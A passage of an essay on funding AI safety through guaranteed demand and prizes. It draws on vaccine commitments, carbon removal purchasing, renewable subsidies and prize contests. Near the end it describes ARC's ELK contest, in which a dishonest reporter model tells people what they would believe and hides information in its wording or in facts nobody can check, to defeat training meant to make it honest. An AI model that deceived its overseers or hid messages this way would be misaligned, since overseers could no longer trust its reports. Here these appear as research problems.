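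Donors may also have to treat competition differently when the target is distant. Gavi held back part of its fund for later entrants, which helped bring in the Serum Institute's cheaper vaccine. But holding money back shrinks the reward for the first developer to succeed. Kremer and Glennerster's original plan would have concentrated the money on the first successful vaccine and relied on a price cap to keep it affordable.

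In the model, a distant target can cost the donor less than a close one, but only if the research is not too expensive. This is because, before the research starts, the company has no private knowledge of its production costs that it could use to get a higher price.

Politics favours AMCs for products that are nearly ready. A company with such a product has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC and for a specification that excludes its rivals, while a team with an early idea has much less to gain. Politicians also like results that arrive before they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs at once, some for products that could arrive soon and some for more ambitious ones. AI safety philanthropists don't face elections, but companies with nearly finished safety products would have the same reason to lobby them.

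## What guaranteed demand did for carbon removal and renewable energy

Carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it) has few natural customers, and AI safety has a similar problem. A company that pays for carbon removal gets little in return apart from progress towards its own climate target, and in most places no law requires it to pay. This differs from the pneumococcal vaccine, which poor countries wanted even when they couldn't afford it.

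Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey set up Frontier in 2022 with $925 million in commitments, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. They planned to spend the money by 2030 on removal methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years. In June 2026, buyers including Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M Group and Anthropic committed another $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

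### Small purchases first, delivery contracts later

The pneumococcal AMC made one offer to every company with a suitable vaccine. Frontier can't do that because nobody knows which removal methods will be cheap and safe at large scale. Instead, it chooses among applicants, and Frontier's *Apply* describes the two main ways it buys carbon removal.

A team with laboratory results can win a prepurchase of $250,000 to $1.5 million from Frontier, which expects the first tonnes within a year or two. Frontier pays upfront and loses the money if the method fails, so a prepurchase is push funding. A more mature supplier can win an offtake, a binding contract usually worth $10 million to $50 million. Frontier's buyers pay an agreed price for each tonne only when the supplier delivers it. To qualify, the supplier's method must already have worked in a small pilot, and the supplier must be able to deliver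 at least 10,000 tonnes within five years. Most of Frontier's money goes into offtakes.

Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, went through both stages. Frontier's buyers became its first customers in 2023, when they prepaid for 1,666 tonnes. After Vaulted delivered them all, the buyers signed a $58.3 million offtake for another 152,480 tonnes, about $382 a tonne. According to Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*, the contract allowed the company to commission three new wells.

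This system takes a lot of expert time. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies. Its buyers have promised to spend a total sum, but a supplier that meets the published criteria still has no guarantee of a sale. Advocates who hope pull funding will save AI safety's few grantmakers work should expect similar problems if they cannot specify exactly what they want.

### How to count a tonne

Some methods make it easy to measure how much carbon they remove. Vaulted can weigh the waste and test its carbon content before pumping it underground. Enhanced weathering is harder to measure, because a supplier spreads crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts with carbon dioxide and rainwater, and then has to estimate the result from soil samples and models. When suppliers add alkaline minerals to the sea, the treated water disperses, so the estimate depends heavily on ocean models.

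In each case the supplier subtracts the emissions of its trucks, machines and electricity from the carbon it removes. A registry checks the data against a protocol and issues a credit for each tonne. Frontier also discounts the volume it buys if the measurement is uncertain. For example, if a supplier expects to remove 10,000 tonnes and the discount is 20 per cent, it can sell only 8,000.

Permanent removal had no independent registries or protocols when Frontier began. Registries have since verified deliveries from all the main methods, which is an achievement for four years. But Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, find few independent assessments of how the methods perform in practice. They describe significant uncertainty about weathering and ocean methods, and about the emissions from the energy that air capture machines use.

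### Many contracts, few deliveries, high prices

By October 2026, Frontier had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal, according to its *Progress* dashboard. The average price was about $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5 per cent. Many of the rest aren't due for years, though Frontier warns that some may never arrive.

Frontier wants methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne, and its recent purchases are no closer to that price. The contracts it added between November 2025 and October 2026 averaged about $415 a tonne. One of the latest, with the Oman-founded company 44.01, works out to $559 a tonne for delivery between 2028 and 2031, based on figures in *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026). It is Frontier's first purchase of a method that turns carbon dioxide into rock underground,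 and first purchases tend to be expensive.

The wider market shows the same pattern. Johnstone and colleagues give these figures for permanent and other new methods, with prices based on a small number of public deals:

| Method | Tonnes contracted in 2025 | Tonnes issued as credits in 2025 | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy with carbon storage | 20,819,157 | 363,142 | $245 | $364 |
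| Bio-oil storage | 5,215,296 | 37,031 | $337 | $362 |
| Biochar (charcoal added to soil) | 2,964,559 | 793,796 | $132 | $136 |
| Direct air capture | 238,453 | 848 | $315 | $593 |
| Enhanced weathering | 197,957 | 19,804 | $303 | $407 |
| Adding alkalinity to water | 117,641 | 3,323 | $451 | $279 |

Economists measure this kind of progress with a learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Meissner, Burke and Taschini (2026), in *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration*, estimate that learning rates are very low or even negative for most carbon removal methods. They attribute this to bottlenecks in the industry. Early suppliers may also have quoted prices before they knew their costs. Only 37 per cent of the deals in the data include a price, and so few plants are operating that it is too early to say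 costs won't fall.

Frontier has a better case on the number of companies. It counts about a dozen working on carbon removal in 2022 and hundreds now, using more than 20 approaches. Most of the founders in its 2023 survey said Frontier had influenced them, but a $100 million XPRIZE contest, government subsidies and Microsoft were also drawing people into the field at the time.

### When the largest customer stopped calling

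Microsoft has bought far more carbon removal than Frontier. S&P Global put Microsoft's contracts at 36.4 million tonnes in spring 2026, compared with 1.8 million for Frontier, the second-largest buyer. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) puts Microsoft's share of all permanent removal at 78.5 per cent, while Meissner and colleagues, who combine several databases, put it at 90 per cent. In 2025 the market's new contracts almost quadrupled to 30 million tonnes, mostly because of Microsoft.

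In April 2026 Microsoft staff began telling carbon removal developers that the company was pausing purchases. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) cites a source who heard that the reasons were financial. Microsoft replied three days later that its programme "has not ended", but at least three developers learned that it was shelving contracts they had been negotiating, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026).

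By mid-July Microsoft had bought about 80 per cent fewer carbon removal credits than in the same period of 2025, and sales across the market had fallen 66 per cent to 18 million tonnes, according to BloombergNEF figures reported in ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%* (2026). These figures are too large to cover only permanent removal. They imply that Microsoft's purchases fell by about 34 million tonnes and total sales by about 35 million, so Microsoft accounts for nearly all of the drop. ESG Post links the cut to the company's spending on AI infrastructure.

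Signed contracts seem to have held. One corporate buyer told S&P Global's news service that there was no widespread renegotiation. The companies in trouble were those that had hired staff or planned plants expecting Microsoft's next order. Rink reports that more than 70 per cent of suppliers looking for finance needed it within three to six months.

Other buyers can't fill the gap soon. At Frontier's average price, its additional $915 million would buy about 2.5 million tonnes. Purchases by everyone except Microsoft and Frontier grew by 151 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025, but from a very small base. Meta, one of Frontier's founders, wasn't among the buyers Frontier named for the second round. In November, Meta was reconsidering its 2030 climate goal because AI had driven up its emissions, according to *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026).

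Frontier now plans 10 to 15 larger purchases with contracts lasting eight to ten years, and it wants every supplier to have a credible route to customers created by law. Governments are moving slowly in that direction. The UK plans to let polluters use removal credits in its carbon market by 2029, and to pay suppliers the difference between the market price and an agreed higher price. Meissner and colleagues expect this to cost about $199 million a year at first. On 2 December, the European Commission's *Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers to invest over €120 million* (2026) announced signed and planned purchases from 13 projects. *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (Schumer, 2026) reports that the United States has delayed its purchase prize. In *Private demand cannot scale carbon sequestration* (2026), the researcher Matt Burgess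 argues that only public demand has any chance of reaching the scale that climate scenarios assume, and that even it may fail.

### What guaranteed prices did for wind and solar

Governments have guaranteed demand for wind and solar power for much longer. In the early 1980s, federal and state tax credits could cover close to half the cost of a wind farm in California, and many wind farms had contracts that fixed the price of their electricity for ten years. The state's wind capacity grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 megawatts by 1986, which was most of the world's total.

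Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, asked whether this boom also produced important inventions. He compared the timing of the policies with the filing of wind patents, and identified the most valuable patents by how often later ones cited them. Filings of highly cited patents fell sharply just as the market began to grow quickly. Nemet suggests that the industry settled quickly on one design, which left little room for a radically different turbine, and that inventors doubted the subsidies would last. Public research funding was also falling, so the demand policies may not have been the only cause of the decline. The study also covers only one industry in one state.

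In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing a price for solar electricity for 20 years, and other countries adopted similar policies. In *The two faces of market support*, Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues (2013) studied how such policies affected nine solar panel makers around the world and interviewed 16 industry experts. They found that market growth gave companies more money to explore new technology. But it gave companies with a mature product an even stronger reason to expand their factories and refine what they already sold, so exploration became a smaller share of their work. Nine case studies can't show how large this shift was across the industry, but they help explain why it happened.

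Suppose an established solar panel costs $1 per watt, and its cost falls 20 per cent each time total production doubles. A new design would cost $3 at first but could reach 70 cents after years of work. A company with a guaranteed buyer this year will make the established panel. After three doublings, that panel costs 51 cents, and the new design no longer looks worth developing. The new design might have reached 30 cents if it had been produced in the same volume, but nobody will fund its development. Silicon panels, a technology from the 1950s, still make up more than nine-tenths of the market.

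Carbon removal may be heading the same way. According to Rink, biomass methods, which use plants and organic waste, made up 96 per cent of the tonnes bought in 2025. Contracts for direct air capture fell by 72 per cent that year. Frontier thinks biomass methods could remove at most 5 billion tonnes a year, while air capture, ocean methods and spreading minerals on land could each exceed 10 billion. Buyers who want tonnes delivered soon have good reason to choose biomass, which is also cheaper than air capture, but their orders do little to improve the methods with more room to grow. Frontier tries to counteract this with prepurchases and research grants. It also refuses to buy biochar, a biomass method that supplied 80 per cent of the tonnes delivered in 2025.

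### Was cheaper good enough?

Supporters of the solar subsidies can reply that governments wanted cheap clean electricity, whether or not it came from a new invention. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) estimates what would have happened without subsidies to customers, using a model in which competing solar panel manufacturers decide how much to invest in better panels. Even if the subsidies had no effect on innovation, they would have raised solar adoption by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2015 and brought more than $15 billion in benefits to society, mainly from lower pollution. Including the improvements that the larger market encouraged raises those benefits by at least 22 per cent, or about $3.3 billion.

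These improvements made existing panels cheaper and more efficient, so Gerarden's result is compatible with Hoppmann's. A subsidy in one country also benefited others, because it led manufacturers to improve panels they sold everywhere. The estimates depend on how well the model describes the companies' choices, but solar prices fell so much over this period that it is hard to call the policy a failure. In wind power, too, the design that won in the 1980s, with three blades facing the wind, still dominates, which suggests the industry did not settle on a bad one.

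### Buying AI safety tools in the same way

The reply works for solar because sunlight doesn't change, so a panel that was useful in 2010 is still useful now. AI models change every few months, and a tool that detects misbehaviour in today's models may miss it in the next generation. If a funder guaranteed to buy thousands of licences for the best tool now available, the tool's maker would have a reason to improve its sales team and user interface, while a team with a different approach would struggle to find investors. A device for checking AI chips is more like a solar panel, since the funder mainly wants a working design to become cheap and common.

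Safety work would be harder to measure than carbon removal, where everyone agrees on the unit. A buyer unsure whether a supplier removed 8,000 or 10,000 tonnes can pay for 8,000. But an interpretability tool that passes 80 per cent of a set of tests might still miss the one kind of deception that matters, and paying 20 per cent less for it would not fix that. Frontier could begin before the protocols existed because it paid for small amounts of early work and used expert judgement. A safety funder could do the same, but it would in effect be making grants until reliable tests were ready.

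The funder would also need to know who will buy the tools once its money runs out. A pledge by AI companies to buy one another's safety tools would be no more dependable than Microsoft's carbon budget, and the companies would be most tempted to cut these purchases when they were spending heavily to keep up with rivals. Unless an audit law provided lasting customers, a start-up would have to recover its costs before the funder's commitment ended, so it would ask a higher price.

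## What prize contests have drawn in, and what they have missed

Unlike Frontier, which picks its suppliers one at a time, a prize contest is open to anybody. Sponsors have run hundreds of contests, but hardly anyone has compared the results with what would have happened otherwise. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) reviewed the evidence in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* and found only one study, on English farm machinery, that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more invention.

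### Medals for ploughs and reapers

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year between 1839 and 1939 and gave prizes for new machines. Some prizes were cash and others were gold or silver medals, and the Society published the list a year ahead. Its engineers tested the entries, and they tested reapers by using them to harvest a working farm.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the Society's records and searched more than 900,000 British patents for the same inventors and machines. Thomas Huckvale, for example, won a prize in 1841 for a hoe that thinned turnips and applied for a patent that September. Inventors tended to file in the year of the show, so Brunt and colleagues could test whether a type of machinery attracted more entrants and patents in years when the Society offered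 more prizes for it.

Offering more prizes attracted more entrants. An extra medal was associated with 12 per cent more entrants, and twice as much cash with 7 per cent more. Dividing the cash into more prizes also helped. Twice as many cash prizes of the same average value were associated with 23 per cent more entrants, while larger prizes were associated with slightly fewer. A typical prize covered only about a third of the price of a single machine, so inventors probably cared more about the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers, than about the money.

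The evidence on patents is weaker. Over the whole century, neither medals nor cash had a detectable effect. An effect appears only between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed timetable. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents and a gold medal with 12 to 16 per cent more, but doubling the cash was associated with an increase of less than 1 per cent.

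Brunt and colleagues trust the results from the rotation years most, because the timetable stopped the Society from favouring machines that were already improving quickly. But such favouritism should have made prizes look more effective in the other years, when they look useless. Longer notice may explain the difference better, since under the rotation inventors knew years ahead when their kind of machine would come up.

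Brunt and colleagues followed inventors who appeared in the records repeatedly and found no sign that prizes made them switch from one type of machine to another, which could have raised patenting in the prize fields without raising invention overall. Inventors who never entered a show also patented more when the Society offered a medal in their field, perhaps because they learned from it which improvements farmers wanted. Some of the extra patents may have covered machines that would have been invented anyway, since anyone about to show a machine to 100,000 visitors has good reason to patent it first.

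This evidence modestly supports prizes, though the finding about gold medals relies on only 16 medals from the whole century. Kudymowa and colleagues looked at six conflicting studies of medals and cash and concluded that prestige is usually the stronger incentive. The Society's medals were valuable partly because farmers were ready to buy the machines. A company that sells tools to AI auditors could also use a medal to attract buyers, but it would still need money to build the tool.

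Prizes can also miss the best inventions. The older Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, which examines several thousand of its awards, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The agricultural society let inventors hold a patent and still win a prize.

### Six modern contests

The best-known recent contests have offered far more cash. XPRIZE, an American non-profit, ran three of the six below. DARPA is the US military's research agency.

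| Contest | Prize money | Result | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari XPRIZE, 1996–2004 | $10 million | Scaled Composites flew a crewed craft to space twice in two weeks | Virgin Galactic began commercial flights with a successor in 2023 |
| DARPA driving challenges, 2004, 2005 and 2007 | $1 million, $2 million and $3.5 million | No winner in 2004, then Stanford, then Carnegie Mellon | Leading team members joined Google's self-driving car project |
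| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | $1 million | A merged team improved predictions of film ratings by 10 per cent | Netflix never put the full winning method into service |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–2018 | $30 million | Nobody reached the Moon in time | One finalist, SpaceIL, crashed a lander there in 2019 |
| Longitude Prize on antibiotic resistance, 2014–2024 | £8 million | Sysmex Astrego's 45-minute test for urinary infections | On sale in Europe |
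| XPRIZE Carbon Removal, 2021–2025 | $100 million | Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on Indian farms, won $50 million | Mati sells removal credits to companies |

The winners of the Netflix Prize achieved the accuracy the company had asked for by combining hundreds of models, but Netflix decided that the extra accuracy was not worth the engineering needed to run them all. By then it was also moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, which made predicted ratings less important. An AI safety funder could easily make the same mistake by rewarding a score on a test, and end up with a method too slow or expensive for any developer to use.

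Finalists in the carbon removal contest had to remove 1,000 tonnes in a year, which required running a real operation rather than a demonstration. Vaulted Deep, which won $8 million, had already sold carbon removal to Frontier's buyers before the award, so it is hard to say how much the contest added.

The driving challenges probably have the best claim to have started an industry. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a doctoral study by Sigurdson that compared scientists who took part in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, the participants worked with 31 per cent more co-authors a year and wrote more often with people from other disciplines. That is good evidence that the contest built a research community, though having more co-authors does not necessarily lead to better cars. According to Kay's *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (2011), the contests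 were only a small part of the work on driverless vehicles that DARPA was funding.

A prize can become obsolete before anyone wins it. XPRIZE announced a $10 million contest for fast, cheap genome sequencing, then cancelled it because, XPRIZE says, the industry had passed the contest's goals without help from the prize. This is a real risk in AI, where a target set for five years may look trivial after two.

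### Do prizes attract ten times their value?

Prize organisers often argue that a prize draws in much more money than it costs. In *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs*, Diamandis (2009) puts the teams' combined spending at 10 to 40 times the prize. Diamandis founded XPRIZE, so he is not a neutral source, but others have repeated similar figures.

Estimates of how much teams spent competing for the Ansari XPRIZE vary widely. Schroeder (2004), in *The Application and Administration of Inducement Prizes in Technology*, gives a ratio of spending to prize money of 40 to 1, which would mean that the teams spent $400 million. Brunt and colleagues say the teams spent more than $100 million, or over 10 times the prize. XPRIZE's own spokesman told Scientific American's *Winner Takes All* that the total was a little over $60 million, or about 6 times the prize.

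The winner, Scaled Composites, accounted for about half of that $60 million. Kay reports that it spent around $30 million to win $10 million. Only three of the 26 teams made a test flight of any kind.

Kudymowa and colleagues found claims that contests draw in between 2 and 50 times the value of the prize. They did not check these claims, and guessed that the average for large prizes is between 2 and 10. They wrongly cite the farm machinery study as evidence that developing a machine cost three times the prize, but that ratio compares the prize with the selling price of one machine. They also suspect that researchers are less likely to study contests that failed, which would make the average look better than it is.

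The ratios usually leave out what the sponsor spends on running the contest. Schroeder puts the ratio for DARPA's first race at 50 to 1, or about $50 million drawn in by a $1 million prize. But DARPA also spent nearly $11 million on organising the race, much of it on safety. Adding that to the prize brings the sponsor's cost to about $12 million and the ratio down to about 4 to 1.

There is a more basic problem. Suppose every team obeys the entry condition from the first section and spends less than its chance of winning multiplied by the prize:

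*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ < (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × *V*

If there is one prize, the teams' true chances of winning can't add up to more than 1. Teams that judged their chances correctly and wanted only the prize would therefore spend no more in total than it is worth. If 26 teams spend $60 million competing for a $10 million prize, at least $50 million of that must come from teams overestimating their chances or wanting something besides the prize.

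Diamandis says that sponsors paid to put their names on spacecraft, and that rich people contributed what he calls "ego money", the sort that otherwise goes on yachts and university buildings. Thomas Kalil, quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues, makes the same point but adds that most areas of science are unlikely to attract such interest. Companies seem unlikely to sponsor a team that checks what AI chips are doing, because that work would not make good television as spaceflight does. A safety funder should therefore not expect anyone else to cover most of the cost.

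Even an accurate ratio of entrants' spending to prize money wouldn't measure how much new effort the prize produced. Suppose entrants spend $60 million competing for a $10 million prize. If they would have spent $35 million on the same projects anyway, and took another $20 million from research that was just as useful, the prize has produced only $5 million of new effort. The sponsor would have done better to give the $10 million away in grants. Under different assumptions, a prize with the same 6 to 1 ratio would be a bargain.

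The teams' spending is also a cost. If ten teams each waste $6 million on the same bad idea, the ratio is the same as if each had spent the money inventing something. The return on a prize is whatever people can do afterwards that they couldn't do before, not the ratio that Schroeder calls a "return on investment". The UK government's *Evidence Review* of 16 prizes reports benefits of 2 to 33 times the cost for one type of prize, but warns that estimates of the longer-term benefits depend heavily on the method.

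### Why 111 teams built efficient cars

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) compares one contest, the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, with economists' theories. The contest offered $10 million for cars that could be manufactured commercially and could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. The researchers interviewed teams, organisers and sponsors, watched the main events and surveyed the entrants.

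In theory, a sponsor should want the most innovation for the least total effort, which usually means a limited number of serious competitors. The Automotive XPRIZE attracted 111 teams with 136 vehicles. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), the teams included start-ups, racing enthusiasts, families and high schools, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Murray says economists are horrified by so much duplication, but she thinks it is acceptable when nobody knows what the solution will look like.

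Theory also assumes that people compete for the money, but many entrants told the researchers that winning was not an important motive. They wanted publicity, new markets or fun. Campbell's thesis on the same contest, *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, found that teams that cared about payment and competition tended to do better, while teams that cared about recognition tended to do worse. That is a problem for proposals to replace cash with medals. Teams in it for the fun put in less effort. These are correlations within one contest, but they suggest that the motives that attract entrants may not be the ones that help them win.

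Campbell also found that 35 per cent of the teams did not exist before the contest. That supports the claim that prizes bring new people into a field, although forming a team for a contest is much easier than building a lasting company. The largest award, $5 million, went to Edison2 for its Very Light Car, which never went into mass production.

The organisers of this contest began with a single class of vehicle and a single race, then had to split the field into two divisions and add two more races. Murray thinks such changes are almost inevitable, and that running a contest properly is expensive. "You can't just put up the money, walk away," she says. A textbook contest would need no such changes, and its only cost would be the prize.

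### The contest that kept its $10 million

Some rule changes do far more damage. In December 2020 XPRIZE launched Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest for convincing substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillet. The main sponsor was ASPIRE, an arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. In the summer of 2022, during the semi-finals, XPRIZE told the teams that ASPIRE would have 90 days to make the first offer whenever a team sought investment.

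FoodNavigator-USA's *Multiple semi-finalists ‘regretfully’ withdraw from XPRIZE competition following mid-contest rule change* (2023) explains why this was unacceptable for a start-up. The right of first refusal covered licensing deals as well as investment. A company that depends on licensing its technology would have had to show ASPIRE each deal and wait up to three months, even though its customers expected secrecy. XPRIZE narrowed the rule but kept the right of first refusal. Several of the best-known companies left, and by January 2023, 20 of the 31 semi-finalists remained.

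Six teams reached the final of XPRIZE's "Feed the Next Billion" contest in July 2024. XPRIZE then announced that nobody had won the three main prizes, worth $10 million in all. Four finalists replied that every team had passed the required tests, and that under the rules the money should go to the three with the highest scores. One of the judges told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score, but a contestant said the published guidelines didn't include one (*XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand*). XPRIZE pointed out that the contest's terms gave its judges complete discretion to declare no winner.

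One finalist thought the contest had made its product worse. To satisfy the judges, a team might raise the protein content to match meat, which could spoil the taste and leave the team with a product it couldn't sell.

With $10 million to share among six equally good finalists, each could expect about $1.7 million. If they had known there was an even chance that the judges would withhold the money, each could have expected only about $830,000. Future entrants in any XPRIZE contest now have reason to account for that risk.

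A sponsor can withhold a prize without breaking its promise to entrants. In 1877 the agricultural society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, tested the entries in a field and decided that none worked well enough. It kept the competition open and gave the medal to an improved machine the following year. Brunt and colleagues think this strictness raised the reputation of the society's awards. XPRIZE could have protected its standards in the same way, by publishing the minimum score and leaving the offer open.

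Wide discretion for judges gives competitors another reason to doubt that they will be paid, but AI safety sponsors will be tempted to allow it as protection against entrants who game the rules.

### Secrets, repeated work and the cost of entering

Burt Rutan, who designed the spacecraft that won the Ansari XPRIZE, said at the launch dinner in 1996 that he had never been so creative. "I'm not going to tell you what I've come up with," he added, because he wanted to win. Diamandis counts over a dozen distinct approaches among the 26 teams, so perhaps half of the teams were working in secret on an approach that another team was also trying.

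Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study of 10,000 software contests in which individual competitors tried less hard as the field grew, but larger fields did better on the most uncertain problems. Less effort from each competitor may therefore be acceptable when the problem is hard. Secrecy is harder to defend in safety research, where a warning sign that one team keeps to itself could matter to every developer.

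The agricultural society reduced secrecy by opening its trials to the public after the judging, printing detailed reports, and letting small inventors inspect the large manufacturers' machines. It could do this because patents protected inventors, and an Act of 1851 let them exhibit a machine before patenting it. AI researchers who publish a method usually have no such protection.

Contests also exclude people who can't afford to enter. Most of the Automotive XPRIZE teams relied on their own money and on friends and family. The Ansari rules required at least 90 per cent private funding. XPRIZE extended the lunar contest's deadline at least three times before ending it, and cited fundraising as one of the reasons, according to Fortune (2018).

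### Paying teams before the finish

The obvious remedy is to pay teams as they make progress. For its 2007 race, DARPA offered 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, depending on performance. Its programme manager told Kay that this kept some of the best competitors in the race, particularly the smaller teams. He was judging his own programme, but it is plausible that a small team would have dropped out without the money. The advances took up $12 million of the $24 million budget, and the prizes only $3.5 million. Because DARPA had to choose which teams deserved the advances, half of the contest's budget was in effect a grant programme.

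Stage payments don't guarantee a result. The lunar contest paid more than $5 million for progress in preparing missions (Associated Press, *Google Lunar X Prize competition ends without a winner*, 2018), but nobody launched in time. The sponsor at least got some tested equipment for its money, and several teams carried on without the prize. XPRIZE still uses stage payments, and in August 2026 it announced interim awards for ten finalists in a $101 million contest on healthy ageing.

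Second and third prizes also reduce the risk of entering. XPRIZE's spokesman said the foundation regretted not offering them in the Ansari contest. In a later study for NASA, the foundation recommended prizes of $150 million, $75 million and $50 million for a crewed vehicle that could reach orbit, partly to keep more than one company in the market.

However, splitting the money can make entrants more cautious. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) reports on a software contest with 184 participants, in which a single large prize produced more novel work than several smaller ones. Another experiment that Kudymowa and colleagues describe found the same in a single contest, but when there was a second contest, people who had won nothing in the first made less effort. The stakes in the software contest were at most $15,000, so neither result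 is strong evidence of how a company would decide whether to spend $20 million. A sponsor could avoid the choice by keeping one large final prize and paying separately for intermediate results.

Netflix's annual $50,000 prizes worked better than its million-dollar final prize. To win one, the leading team had to publish its method, which reduced the secrecy and let everyone else build on the work. Netflix put two algorithms from the first year's winning entry into its service, and they were still running years after it had decided not to use the entry that won the final prize.

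## What prizes in AI have produced so far

Prizes for AI safety have been small compared with those for spaceflight or carbon removal. Seven of them have paid less than $1 million in total since 2017, while the Ansari XPRIZE paid $10 million for one spacecraft. The exception in AI is DARPA's $29.5 million contest for systems that repair software. The small contests are good evidence of who enters and what they submit, but they tell us much less about what a $100 million prize would do.

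### Prizes for ideas

Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (2017) introduced the first contest, a broad one that offered $5,000 for publicly posted work containing new ideas about alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and made the final decisions, which the rules described as subjective.

The AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries in two months, and the organisers tripled the prize money to $15,000, according to Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*. First prize went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can ruin a measure. The second round drew 37 entries. Its first prize went to a paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, both of the Australian National University, with Everitt also at DeepMind,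 according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev.

Participation then fell sharply. The third round had 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and the fourth had 10 entries, although it stayed open for more than five months. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* that they were closing the contest because they didn't think it was worth continuing in that form. Prize money had not run short, since the contest paid about $375 for each entry received in the first round and $2,000 in the last.

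LessWrong's short history of the prize cites a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. A reader who commented on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* suggested instead that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered early on, then gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. The reader was guessing from the fall in numbers, but had felt the same discouragement in the second round.

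If that is right, the contest drew in newcomers and then lost them to people who already worked in the field. The organisers had encouraged both groups. When a professional researcher asked whether to leave the contest to others, the organisers replied that they didn't want to exclude experts.

It is doubtful how much of the work would not have happened without the prize. One entrant in the first round thanked the organisers for the push to write a post that had been waiting for a while, and another wrote down an idea because of the prize after thinking about it for several months. A few thousand dollars can plausibly prompt people to write up ideas they already have, but it is much less likely to have produced a technical paper like Everitt and Hutter's, which a university researcher has good reason to write anyway.

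In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, offered prizes for work on a far narrower question. *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited ways to train a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault with a camera pointed at it. One AI model, the predictor, forecasts what will happen. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft correctly even though the video looks normal. An honest reporter would then say the diamond is gone, while a bad one would say whatever a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every case people can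 check, so ordinary training may produce either one.

ARC judged proposals by trying to break them. Its staff looked for a situation in which the proposed training would still favour the bad reporter, and they paid for proposals that survived every such counterexample ARC had already listed. The Alignment Research Center's account of the results shows how this worked:

1. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening, because the bad reporter always gives the same answer to the same video.
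2. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that picks at random among the stories that fit the video. Its answers vary, but they aren't true. ARC had listed this trick already, so the best of these proposals got $1,000 honourable mentions.
3. Others proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI model with some task. A bad reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words.
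4. Some of these entrants had closed that loophole by stripping out the wording and requiring answers to be consistent. ARC could then defeat them only by supposing that the reporter hides information in facts nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the Moon. Forcing ARC to make that extra assumption earned a full prize.

ARC could still break the winning entries, but only with more effort. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal.

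ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples new to its staff. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the staff wrote that they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. They also admitted that their standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000 in an early batch, but he couldn't receive the prize because he sat on ARC's board. He had spent 20 to 30 hours on them, much of it as leisure, and didn't think they amounted to substantive progress on alignment. His experience was typical of the contest, which drew a few dozen hours of work each from clever people, many of whom arrived at the same ideas. The contest's question is still open. ARC later turned to a mathematical problem of its own, how to formalise the assumption that quantities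 are unrelated until someone shows otherwise.

### Eight years of prizes for one question

The alignment problem of corrigibility has now attracted three separate prizes. An AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. Ryan Carey won $2,500 for a paper on the subject in the last round of the 2018 contest.

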